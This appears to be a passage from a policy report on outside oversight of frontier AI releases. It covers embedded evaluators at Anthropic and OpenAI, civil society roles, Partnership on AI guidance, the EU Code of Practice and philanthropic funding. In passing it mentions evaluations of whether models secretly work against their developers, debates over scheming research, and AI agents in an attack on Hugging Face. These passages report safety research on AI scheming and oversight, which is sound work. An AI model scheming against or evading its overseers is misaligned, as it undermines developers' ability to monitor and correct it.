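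In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said this access should let evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying it, and speak directly to employees, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. This would be much closer to compliance checking than testing a finished model is.

Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator on 18 September. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which had adopted the Forum's standard terms for evaluations, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. McCandlish said METR's November report on the pace of development came from a separate project that had begun well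 before the pledge, so the report doesn't show how well this arrangement works.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. It linked the agreements to the White House accord it had signed in September. The initial work covers alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and safeguards during training and internal use.

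| Assessor | Task | Published terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards; probably a second assessment, of monitoring | METR sets priorities within that run and the agreed access |
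| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on the evaluation. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, which is far more access than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

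Apollo still has much less access than an employee. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo can talk to staff OpenAI has authorised, and can suggest others. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is also narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

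In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff helps evaluators learn what they have overlooked. Evaluators can search training records for problems they already suspect, but they may need an employee to point out others.

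Mother Jones goes further, arguing that OpenAI controls too much for the assessments to count as independent. In many cases OpenAI can approve both the individual members of an assessor's team and the staff they meet. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses, but the details of the agreements support much of the criticism.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees outside the approved group. These are fair reasons to start small, especially since no law required the programme, but a limited pilot is not the employee-like access that Altman promised without any such qualification. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will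 do, but also concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment.

The publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. Apollo will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects the report.

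Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what it learns from interviews with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or a misunderstood remark, but it also lets the company block testimony that might be the only evidence of an ignored warning. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

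Goodfire has a different role and probably shouldn't count as an independent check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks like contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company is in an awkward position to criticise a client that might buy it. Goodfire may still do more to make OpenAI's models safer than an assessor whose main product is a public report.

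### What evaluators asked for

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full editorial control, no significant business with the company beyond the evaluation, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They also asked that each developer host several evaluators with different expertise and let them report disagreements.

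GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later, agrees that evaluators should work inside developers, and argues that this gives a company stronger security controls than remote access. It recommends starting with three subjects: how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper co-wrote it and also signed the Forum's letter, so the two documents are not entirely independent.

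OpenAI issued its own four priorities and seven principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. The table compares the two outside proposals with the terms OpenAI later gave Apollo.

| | AI Evaluator Forum | GovAI | OpenAI's terms for Apollo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
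| Access | Equivalent to senior staff doing similar assessments | Employee-like | Agreed claims and models, authorised staff |
| Duration | No fixed length | Continuous | Four months |
| Disclosure | Findings and evidence, after limited redactions | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain |
| Escalation | Direct contact with the board and other oversight bodies | A clear mechanism | A protocol for oversight and disputes |

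All three accept that evaluators should publish and that some information should stay secret. They differ most on how quickly evaluators can share bad news. OpenAI's repair period resembles the practice in software security, where researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before telling the public. This delay makes sense when attackers could exploit the flaw, but less sense when the finding is that a company ignored its own safety policy, since keeping that secret protects only the company. If a release is due within days, an evaluator also needs to reach someone with the power to stop it, which is why the Forum's request for direct contact with the board matters.

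The Forum's conditions don't give evaluators a vote on releases, and neither do GovAI's main recommendations, which concern scrutiny and escalation. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. He also proposed letting regulators block a commercial release, or even internal training or use, if the risk was unacceptable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

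There is a good case for separating evaluation from the decision to release a model. If evaluators could veto releases, they would share responsibility for every model they let through, and developers who choose their own evaluators would have even more reason to pick lenient ones. But without a veto, an evaluator can't stop a company from releasing a model it has proved dangerous.

Three of the letter's signatories, Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann and Conrad Stosz, held senior posts at Transluce but signed in a personal capacity. Two months later Transluce agreed to access limited to people and materials that OpenAI had approved, well short of the letter's stated minimum. This suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power, though they may also have decided that partial access was worthwhile. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

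### Doubts about embedded evaluation

Even an evaluator with perfect access might not know how to interpret what it sees. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute criticised research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions or exaggerated their results. Researchers replied that extreme test scenarios show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if they don't show that it will misbehave in ordinary use.

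Inside access can help with this weakness. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's real internal use of its models, as well as in tests designed to provoke such attempts. José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who told Transformer that AI evaluation was "in disarray", signed the Forum's letter calling for embedded evaluators. But evaluators with access to more data can still be unsure what it means. METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret the evidence on the pace of development.

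There are also few evaluators, and developers often use the same ones. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, that METR and Apollo were among the outside groups it had worked with on testing. By November 2026, METR was working with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and had also introduced the idea behind both companies' safety policies. If METR tends to overlook a kind of risk, that risk may be missing from both companies' assessments.

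More funding could increase the number of evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. But Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when people trust the technology. Whether Accenture meets the Forum's condition on commercial ties depends on what other business it does with Anthropic.

Confidentiality is harder to solve. METR wrote that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk at Anthropic "were redacted", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Forum's conditions might not have prevented this, because they allow redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property and public safety, which are close to the two reasons McCandlish gave. A second body with access to the full evidence, such as a regulator or another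 evaluator, could check whether the redactions were justified and whether the conclusions follow. The public would still have to trust somebody, but it wouldn't have to rely only on one evaluator and the company that invited it.

Companies have secrets to protect, and outside evaluators can be attacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on company devices that stay on site, as in OpenAI's summer pilot, reduces the risk of leaks and still lets them publish their conclusions.

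A developer can also stop inviting evaluators or offer them worse terms next time. Publicity makes this more damaging for the developer, as the reaction to OpenAI's November programme showed, and the Forum wants funding arrangements that would let evaluators keep operating despite a dispute. But funding doesn't give evaluators access. Amodei's proposed law would guarantee it, whereas under a voluntary pilot the company can let the agreement expire.

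## Representation as the ground for civil society's role

Outside evaluators can estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, but their expertise doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable or who should bear it. Civil society organisations base their claim to a role on these questions. They argue that release decisions rest on value judgements about risk, that the people who bear the risk should have a say, and that civil society can speak for them, though each step of this argument can be disputed.

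### Values, risks and who speaks for whom

Artists and small businesses can use an image generator with open weights for free, but people can also use it to make sexual images of women without their consent. Tests can measure how easily the model produces such images, and a marginal-risk analysis can estimate how much the release adds to the problem, but neither can determine how many victims would be too many given the benefits.

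Values also influence what developers measure. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Academics, non-profits and other outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. But only developers could report reliably on matters such as where their data came from and who moderated it, and they often gave this reporting low priority unless it helped sell a product or a regulator required it.

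Some release decisions don't need a debate about values. If a model reveals private data it was trained on, nearly everyone would want the developer to fix that before release. The argument from representation applies best when a release helps some people and harms others.

The principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them is appealing but hard to apply to published weights. Anyone in the world can download them, so nearly everyone has some stake in the release, but some people have much more at stake than others. A woman whose former partner wants revenge has more to fear from an image generator than most people, while a designer who can't afford a commercial one loses out if the developer withholds the weights. A fair process would have to hear from people in both positions.

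People can also influence decisions without taking part in them directly. Pedestrians don't approve the design of new cars, but they elect governments that set safety rules, and they can sue. These channels work less well for AI models because no law fully settles how developers release them, and most of the world's population can't vote in the countries where the leading developers are based. Civil society partly fills this gap, which legislation could also narrow.

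The argument is weakest where it assumes that civil society organisations represent the people affected. Nobody elected these organisations to speak for everyone at risk from a model. A trade union has members who pay dues and can leave, but many advocacy groups have only staff, a board and donors, often including foundations. The organisations also disagree with each other. According to Mozilla, over 1,800 people signed an open letter in October 2023, coordinated by Mozilla and Columbia University, which argued that "openness is an antidote not a poison". Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Both sides claimed to act in the public interest, and a developer seeking civil society's approval can choose the groups that already agree with it.

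An organisation that helps victims of image abuse knows how the images spread and which platforms ignore complaints, even if no victim voted for it. It also doesn't profit from the model's release. Developers therefore have good reason to hear its evidence and answer it publicly, but not to give it a veto on everyone's behalf.

### From being told to having a vote

Organisations often say they have "involved" civil society without explaining what it could do. The differences are large.

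| Level | What an outside group can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | Learn about a decision and object to it | OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019 |
| Consulted | Comment on a text or plan that somebody else controls | Public comments on the Partnership on AI's draft guidance, 2023–24 |
| Drafting | Help to write the text | The working group for the same guidance |
| Voting | Approve or block the result | No well-known release of a major model |

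During GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI consulted activists who worked on disinformation and online abuse, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI alone decided what to do with their views. Even helping to draft best practices gives a group little power over releases if developers can ignore them.

### Writing the Partnership on AI's guidance

In early 2023 Solaiman found that discussions about release had no default convener. The Partnership on AI, which had worked on publication norms since 2019, was trying to become one. It formed a steering committee on AI safety in December 2022. Its *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023) lists committee members from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta, alongside the American Civil Liberties Union, the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, and research institutes in Canada, the US and the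 UK.

The drafting began in April 2023 with a workshop co-hosted by IBM. More than 40 institutions took part in some way, but Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* names only 15 members of the working group:

- Eight worked for Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI.
- Five worked for research or policy institutes: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley, the Future Society and GovAI.
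- Two worked for the Partnership itself.

None of the contributors came from a trade union, a consumer organisation or a victims' group. Some of the institutes do useful research on how AI affects the public, but that doesn't make them accountable to the public. The Partnership cautions that the text doesn't represent the views of the contributors or their employers. This let people negotiate more freely, but it meant that no company had promised to follow the guidance it helped write, and no civil society group had formally approved it.

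The Partnership published the draft on 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI safety summit was held at Bletchley Park. It invited comments until 15 January 2024 and expected to publish a revision that spring. It released supportive statements with the draft (Partnership on AI, 2023), including one from the ACLU's Esha Bhandari, who called the draft a critical contribution but said that updated regulation was urgently needed for already documented harms.

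The Partnership urged the governments meeting at Bletchley to include a wider range of groups, but they mostly did not. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* describes limited civil society participation there. A later summit in Paris had a multistakeholder steering committee and working groups, but their influence varied and access to the main event was restricted.

### How the advice depends on the model and its release

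To use the guidance, a developer chooses one of three capability levels and one of four release types. "Specialised" models do a narrow task, such as generating music. "Advanced" models include chatbots and most image generators. "Frontier" models significantly exceed the current state of the art. The release can be open, restricted to an API or hosted service, closed, or for research. The Partnership asks developers to follow up to 22 guidelines, with more applying when a model is more capable or more widely available. Most guidelines include baseline practices, which are the minimum, and recommended practices that go further.

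All 22 apply to a frontier model with restricted access, such as one that a developer plans to build well ahead of its rivals and sell access to through an API.

1. *Before development.* The developer forecasts what the model will be able to do. It also writes a "pre-systems card" describing its planned data, tests and safety measures. It then starts with a smaller version and addresses risks as it scales up.
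2. *Before release.* It tests the model itself, gives outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to test it too, and hires independent experts and affected users to look for flaws. It assesses the effects on human rights. It also publishes the model's "key ingredients", such as its size and the approach to training data, unless that would be dangerous.
3. *At release.* It tries the model in limited settings before considering full deployment. It verifies who its customers are, limits how fast they can send requests, and filters content.
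4. *After release.* It monitors use, notifies regulators and partners of critical incidents, and has criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model.

Other guidelines apply throughout. For instance, the developer should pay its data labelers more than a local living wage, and consult affected communities about how severe a risk to jobs must be before the developer has to disclose it.

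The same developer would get no such list if it wanted to publish the weights. The Partnership advises developers of frontier models to start with staged and restricted access, and to consider openness once they have shown that their safeguards are adequate. The developer of an open music generator gets only ten guidelines. Monitoring the model is optional, and reading users' comments on sites such as GitHub could be enough.

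Developers can use the definition of "frontier" to avoid the cautious advice. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and called it the first frontier-level open model. Yet a model that only matches the best closed models may not be "frontier" under the Partnership's definition, because it doesn't significantly advance the state of the art.

The guidelines for closed frontier models are surprisingly light. They don't include the external evaluations that the Partnership wants before a restricted release, or any procedure for reporting incidents. These omissions were easier to justify in 2023, when people mainly worried about what the public would do with a model. But in July 2026, most of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI model.

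The guidance also gives people outside the process less of a say than the argument from representation calls for. Even for frontier models, the baseline practice is to provide feedback channels for direct users and businesses that build on the model. The guidance only recommends seeking the views of people who are affected by the model without using it, as women shown in fake sexual images usually are.

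### What the comments changed

The draft was addressed to the organisations that train models. Commenters pointed out that many other organisations influence what happens after training, especially when the weights are open. Partnership on AI took up this point at a workshop with GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, on 11 April 2024. The Partnership's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* (2024) reports that 50 experts from industry, universities and civil society attended, and that an official from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration gave the opening remarks. Participants discussed how to reduce harm without making open models less accessible, and who should do what.

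The resulting report, Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, came out in July 2024. It assigns each of 15 measures to one or more kinds of organisation. To reduce sexual image abuse, for example, a developer can remove harmful material from its training data, and people who adapt the model can add filters. Hosting sites can act against versions made for such abuse, app makers can give users a way to report images, and social media platforms can limit their spread.

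In November 2024, Partnership on AI published three checklists based on this work and the original guidance, covering frontier models with restricted access, advanced open models, and frontier models that a company uses inside its own products. The checklist for open models changed the most. Hosting sites could, for instance, review a model's documentation before letting anyone upload it. But the Partnership warns that this might turn a neutral platform into a publisher and would fit badly with projects that change constantly. It also warns that licences banning harmful uses may drive people to models with fewer restrictions, and so reduce investment in the safest ones.

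The consultation changed the guidance. Sharing the work makes sense for image abuse, which a developer can't stop alone, but it also spreads the blame, which suits developers. In its accounts of the comments, the Partnership doesn't say which groups made them, so outsiders can't tell whether civil society or companies pushed for this change, or which suggestions the Partnership rejected. The Partnership kept the cautious advice on open frontier models on its website.

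### Whether developers followed the advice

The best available evidence comes from two progress reports by the Partnership. They cover what developers disclose about their models after release, but not whether the guidance affected decisions to release them.

Pratt and Tanjaya (2025), in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, examined four practices: sharing information on how people use models, supporting research on social impacts, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They found that developers collected some of this information but generally didn't publish it. Most had a way for users to send feedback, for example, but rarely summarised what users said. Civil society and academics led research on labour and environmental effects. The obstacles included trade secrets, fear of legal scrutiny, and lack of agreement on who should report what, which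 made it easy for each organisation to blame another.

The second report, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers 13 developers and draws on more than 150 documents. It rates progress since 2025 separately for the leaders on each practice and for the other developers.

| Practice | Leaders' progress | Everyone else's progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
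| Sharing information on use | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Research on social impacts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The web page gives both ratings for everyone else's progress on sharing information about use, without explaining why. Whichever rating is right, improvement was uneven, and the public still couldn't tell how common serious incidents and most kinds of misuse were. The improvement in sharing information about use is notable because Wan and colleagues found in late 2025 that no company provided detailed statistics on the use of its flagship model.

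The ratings don't show that the guidance caused any of this. Customers, new laws and competitors' disclosures may have had more influence. One test would be to compare the developers that helped write the guidance with the rest. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the 13 developers, and six of them (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had staff in the working group. If those six improved no faster than the others, taking part probably did little to change their behaviour. Even if they improved faster, their size and public profile might explain it.

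The Partnership's work has reached policymakers more visibly. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) notes that a report by NIST, the US government's standards institute, cited the 2025 study. But no available evidence shows that a developer delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because of the guidance. The Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, acknowledged the wider problem in July 2026, saying that the field of responsible AI had enough principles but lacked proof of good practice. Partnership on AI (2026) announced a public platform, due to open in spring 2027, for tracking what organisations actually do.

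### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, had lost confidence in the Partnership well before the guidance appeared, and resigned on 13 October 2020. When it joined in about 2019, it hoped to help establish good practices and hold companies to account, but its *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* already argued that ethical principles needed to be backed by binding rules.

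Access Now gave two main reasons in its resignation letter for leaving the Partnership. The first was that civil society's role was shrinking, and Access Now had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. The second was that the members disagreed so deeply that the Partnership's publications were of little use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and recognised that the Partnership would not support one.

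Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's director, replied that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years and that changing an industry takes time. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reports that she pointed to small changes in companies' behaviour, and to Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection contest. She also cited examples from the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies or organisations involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case whether taking a position would be useful.

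Lyons had a fair point about time, since the Partnership didn't publish its most detailed guidance on releasing models until three years later. But that guidance has the weakness Access Now complained about, because companies can take part without changing anything. Non-profits and civic groups made up over half of the Partnership's more than 100 members in 2020, but Access Now's experience shows that having more members doesn't necessarily mean having more influence. Amazon and Microsoft were also members and sold facial recognition, so an organisation seeking consensus could hardly call for a ban on it.

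The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation stayed in the Partnership while leading or supporting bans on facial recognition in cities and legislatures. Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling the technology to US police in June 2020, during mass protests against racism and police violence. The timing suggests that public pressure did more than discussions among members, although one episode can't establish that. The ACLU later joined the steering committee for the release guidance, so a group can work with companies and also campaign against them.

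### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union tried a similar process, backed by law. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models, to document their models and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to the public. The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting the Act's mandatory requirements.

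Nearly 1,000 participants began work in September 2024. They included developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, academics and civil society organisations. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, divided them into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Rishi Bommasani of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung, who had also been in the Partnership's working group.

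The 1,000 participants commented on each draft in writing and at meetings, so most of them were consulted but did not draft the text. It would have been hard to involve so many people in any other way.

| Date | Version | Notable features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | Large-scale discrimination is among the listed systemic risks |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | More detailed commitments and ways to measure them |
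| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Discrimination moves to a list of risks that companies may consider |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code | Four risks are compulsory, and companies must look for others |

The change in the third draft angered civil society organisations because a company could have signed the Code without examining whether its model discriminated on a large scale. The final Code always requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Several of these already appeared in leading developers' own safety policies. Companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. Civil society recovered part of what it had lost, but a company still has more freedom to conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk for its model than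 to skip a test for cyberattacks.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that developers had better access than everyone else. The chairs held separate workshops for developers, while other participants relied mainly on written comments and large online meetings where they could vote for questions they wanted answered. The Act itself makes a similar distinction, letting the AI Office invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code and saying that civil society, academics and others may "support the process".

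Some special access is justified because developers know which measures are feasible, and a code that none of them would sign is not much use. The chairs could have gained the same information with less suspicion by publishing records of the separate workshops and then letting other participants respond. Developers didn't get everything they wanted. The final Code normally requires independent outside evaluators for the most capable models, although a company can be exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

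The Code came out more than two months late. On 18 July, the Commission followed it with guidelines on which companies and models the rules cover, and the legal duties applied from 2 August 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). About two dozen companies were on the first list of signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

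Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Several of the most important developers of open-weight models therefore stayed out, as with the Frontier Model Forum, though the Act still applies to models they offer in the EU. A large coalition of copyright holders, many of whom had taken part, also rejected the final Code as inadequate.

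Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024), published soon after the Code's first draft, recommended that the EU revise its guidance regularly, adapt it to different models and releases, and cover hosting sites and app makers as well as developers. The larger difference between the two processes is that a developer risks some embarrassment if it ignores the Partnership's guidance, but a fine if it fails to meet the Act's requirements. Civil society had a smaller role in writing the Code than the ACLU and others had in writing the Partnership's guidance, but the changes it won in the Code matter more.

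### Pressure from outside

Civil society groups can influence release practices without being invited to. In March 2024, the US government was deciding whether to restrict models with open weights. Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and other civil society groups and academics wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in support of openness. CDT (2024) also filed its own comments that week. The government's July report recommended monitoring over restrictions, which was close to what the groups had wanted. But Meta and GitHub had also made submissions, and academic work on marginal risk supported the same conclusion, so the outcome can't be attributed to civil society alone.

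Other groups grade companies publicly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a safety index and gave its highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic. Such an index puts pressure on companies that care about their reputation, and some of them answered the institute's questions. But the institute chose the criteria, and a group more worried about discrimination or jobs could reasonably have produced a different ranking.

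Complaints about a particular release can be more exact. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until weeks later. PauseAI, a campaign group, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, and in August it organised a letter from 60 British politicians accusing the company of breaking promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google said it was meeting its commitments. By the time of the letter, the model had been available for five months, so the complaint could at most affect later releases.

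New laws give such complaints more force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its own safety policy. A California law that took effect that January requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, so the group could also allege a breach of the law. OpenAI denied the allegation and argued that the safeguards were necessary only for models that were also highly autonomous. The group had no inside access and raised a serious question just by comparing two public documents, but only the state could enforce the law.

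Pressure on a company can work within days when many people can see the harm. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were turning photographs of women and children into sexualised images. A coalition of advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their app stores. That month xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Regulators in several countries were also acting, so it is unclear how much the groups' pressure contributed. The company could respond quickly because it ran the image generator on its own servers.

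## Funding and agenda-setting by philanthropies

Few campaign groups and outside evaluators have customers or dues-paying members, so many depend on philanthropic money from foundations, wealthy individuals, and funds that pool several donors' gifts. Most donors don't release models or control how others release theirs. But many people outside companies can work on release practices only because someone pays them, and whoever pays can influence which problems they work on.

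### Why donors might pay

Better release practices are largely what economists call a public good, because people can benefit from them without paying and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Suppose a reliable test for dangerous biological knowledge would cost $5 million to develop and would save each of ten developers $1 million. Together they would save twice what the test cost, but no developer would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for the others. Companies are therefore likely to spend too little on such work, even if their managers care about safety, but a donor who wants the test to exist can pay for it.

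The case for philanthropic funding is stronger for methods that many organisations can reuse than for a routine test of one company's model. The company gets much of the benefit of a routine test, because it can fix problems before launch and reassure its customers. A donor who pays for the test is partly subsidising a business that could afford it.

Another reason to keep a company's money away from the people who test its models is that many evaluators are small and can easily come to depend on a single client, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They compare this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They write that research on financial auditing shows that such incentives bias findings in favour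 of management.

A donor with no AI product to sell has less reason than a developer to want a model to pass a safety test. But donors who give because they think AI is dangerous may have the opposite bias, and may be more willing to renew a grant that produced alarming results.

### What the grants have paid for

Donors fund testing and advocacy, hold meetings, and steer what researchers study. Grant announcements show the tests, campaigns and meetings, but donors' influence on research is harder to see because it also depends on which proposals nobody funded.

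The largest grants for testing have gone to a few organisations. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million. TED hosts the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to support large projects. In RAND's *Canary*, RAND president Jason Matheny welcomed the chance to assess frontier systems while companies were still developing them, when tests can be most useful for a release decision.

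By August 2026 METR was raising money much faster. Its *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments over six months, for work including risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and tests of companies' monitoring systems. That is more than four times METR's share of the Canary grant, although the money may take years to arrive. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also tests models, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

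Other donors pay people to influence the rules. The Frontier AI Fund, managed by the advisory group Longview Philanthropy, supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* lists research, advocacy and communications among the organisations' activities and describes the aim as shaping both the development and the regulation of advanced AI.

The best-known joint pledge came on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit. MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* names ten foundations, including Ford, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Open Society, that were together contributing more than $200 million. They chose five priorities that US Vice President Kamala Harris had identified, including the transparency and accountability of AI models and companies, and planned to convene people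 from different sectors the following year. Not all of this money was new, since the foundations were "already investing" the $200 million, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest*.

Six of the ten helped found another coalition, Humanity AI, in October 2025. Its ten founding members committed $500 million over five years. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, each foundation makes its own grants in line with shared priorities (democracy, education, culture, work and security), and a pooled fund makes joint grants.

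The pooled fund announced its first grants on 12 May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). It allotted $8 million to twelve organisations and reserved another $10 million for an open call. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the recipients. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigned for open weights in 2024, and the Partnership on AI, which wrote the 2023 release guidance, received $500,000 each, together an eighth of the $8 million. The largest grant, $3 million, went to a project led by the research institute Data & Society to bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities could influence AI.

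The headline figures are therefore a poor guide to how much money goes into release practices. Most of Humanity AI's priorities concern what happens once people are using AI at work, in schools or in elections. That is a reasonable choice, but it leaves the details of testing and release mainly to donors worried about catastrophes.

### The AI Safety Fund

Developers and philanthropies have jointly funded work on testing through the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum announced on 25 October 2023. The money came from the Forum's four founding companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic partners (Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and McGovern foundations). The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives the total as more than $10 million but does not give the companies' share.

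The fund's main purpose was to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. That July, the companies had promised the White House that they would make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws, and the Forum also saw the fund as helping them keep that promise.

The companies at first left the running of the fund to the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, which took advice from a committee of independent experts, experienced grantmakers, and experts from AI companies. The first grants, in April 2024, went to researchers whom the fund had approached, with an open competition to follow. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, projects could study only deployed versions of models. Companies therefore did not have to share unreleased models, but the research came too late to inform the release of the models under study.

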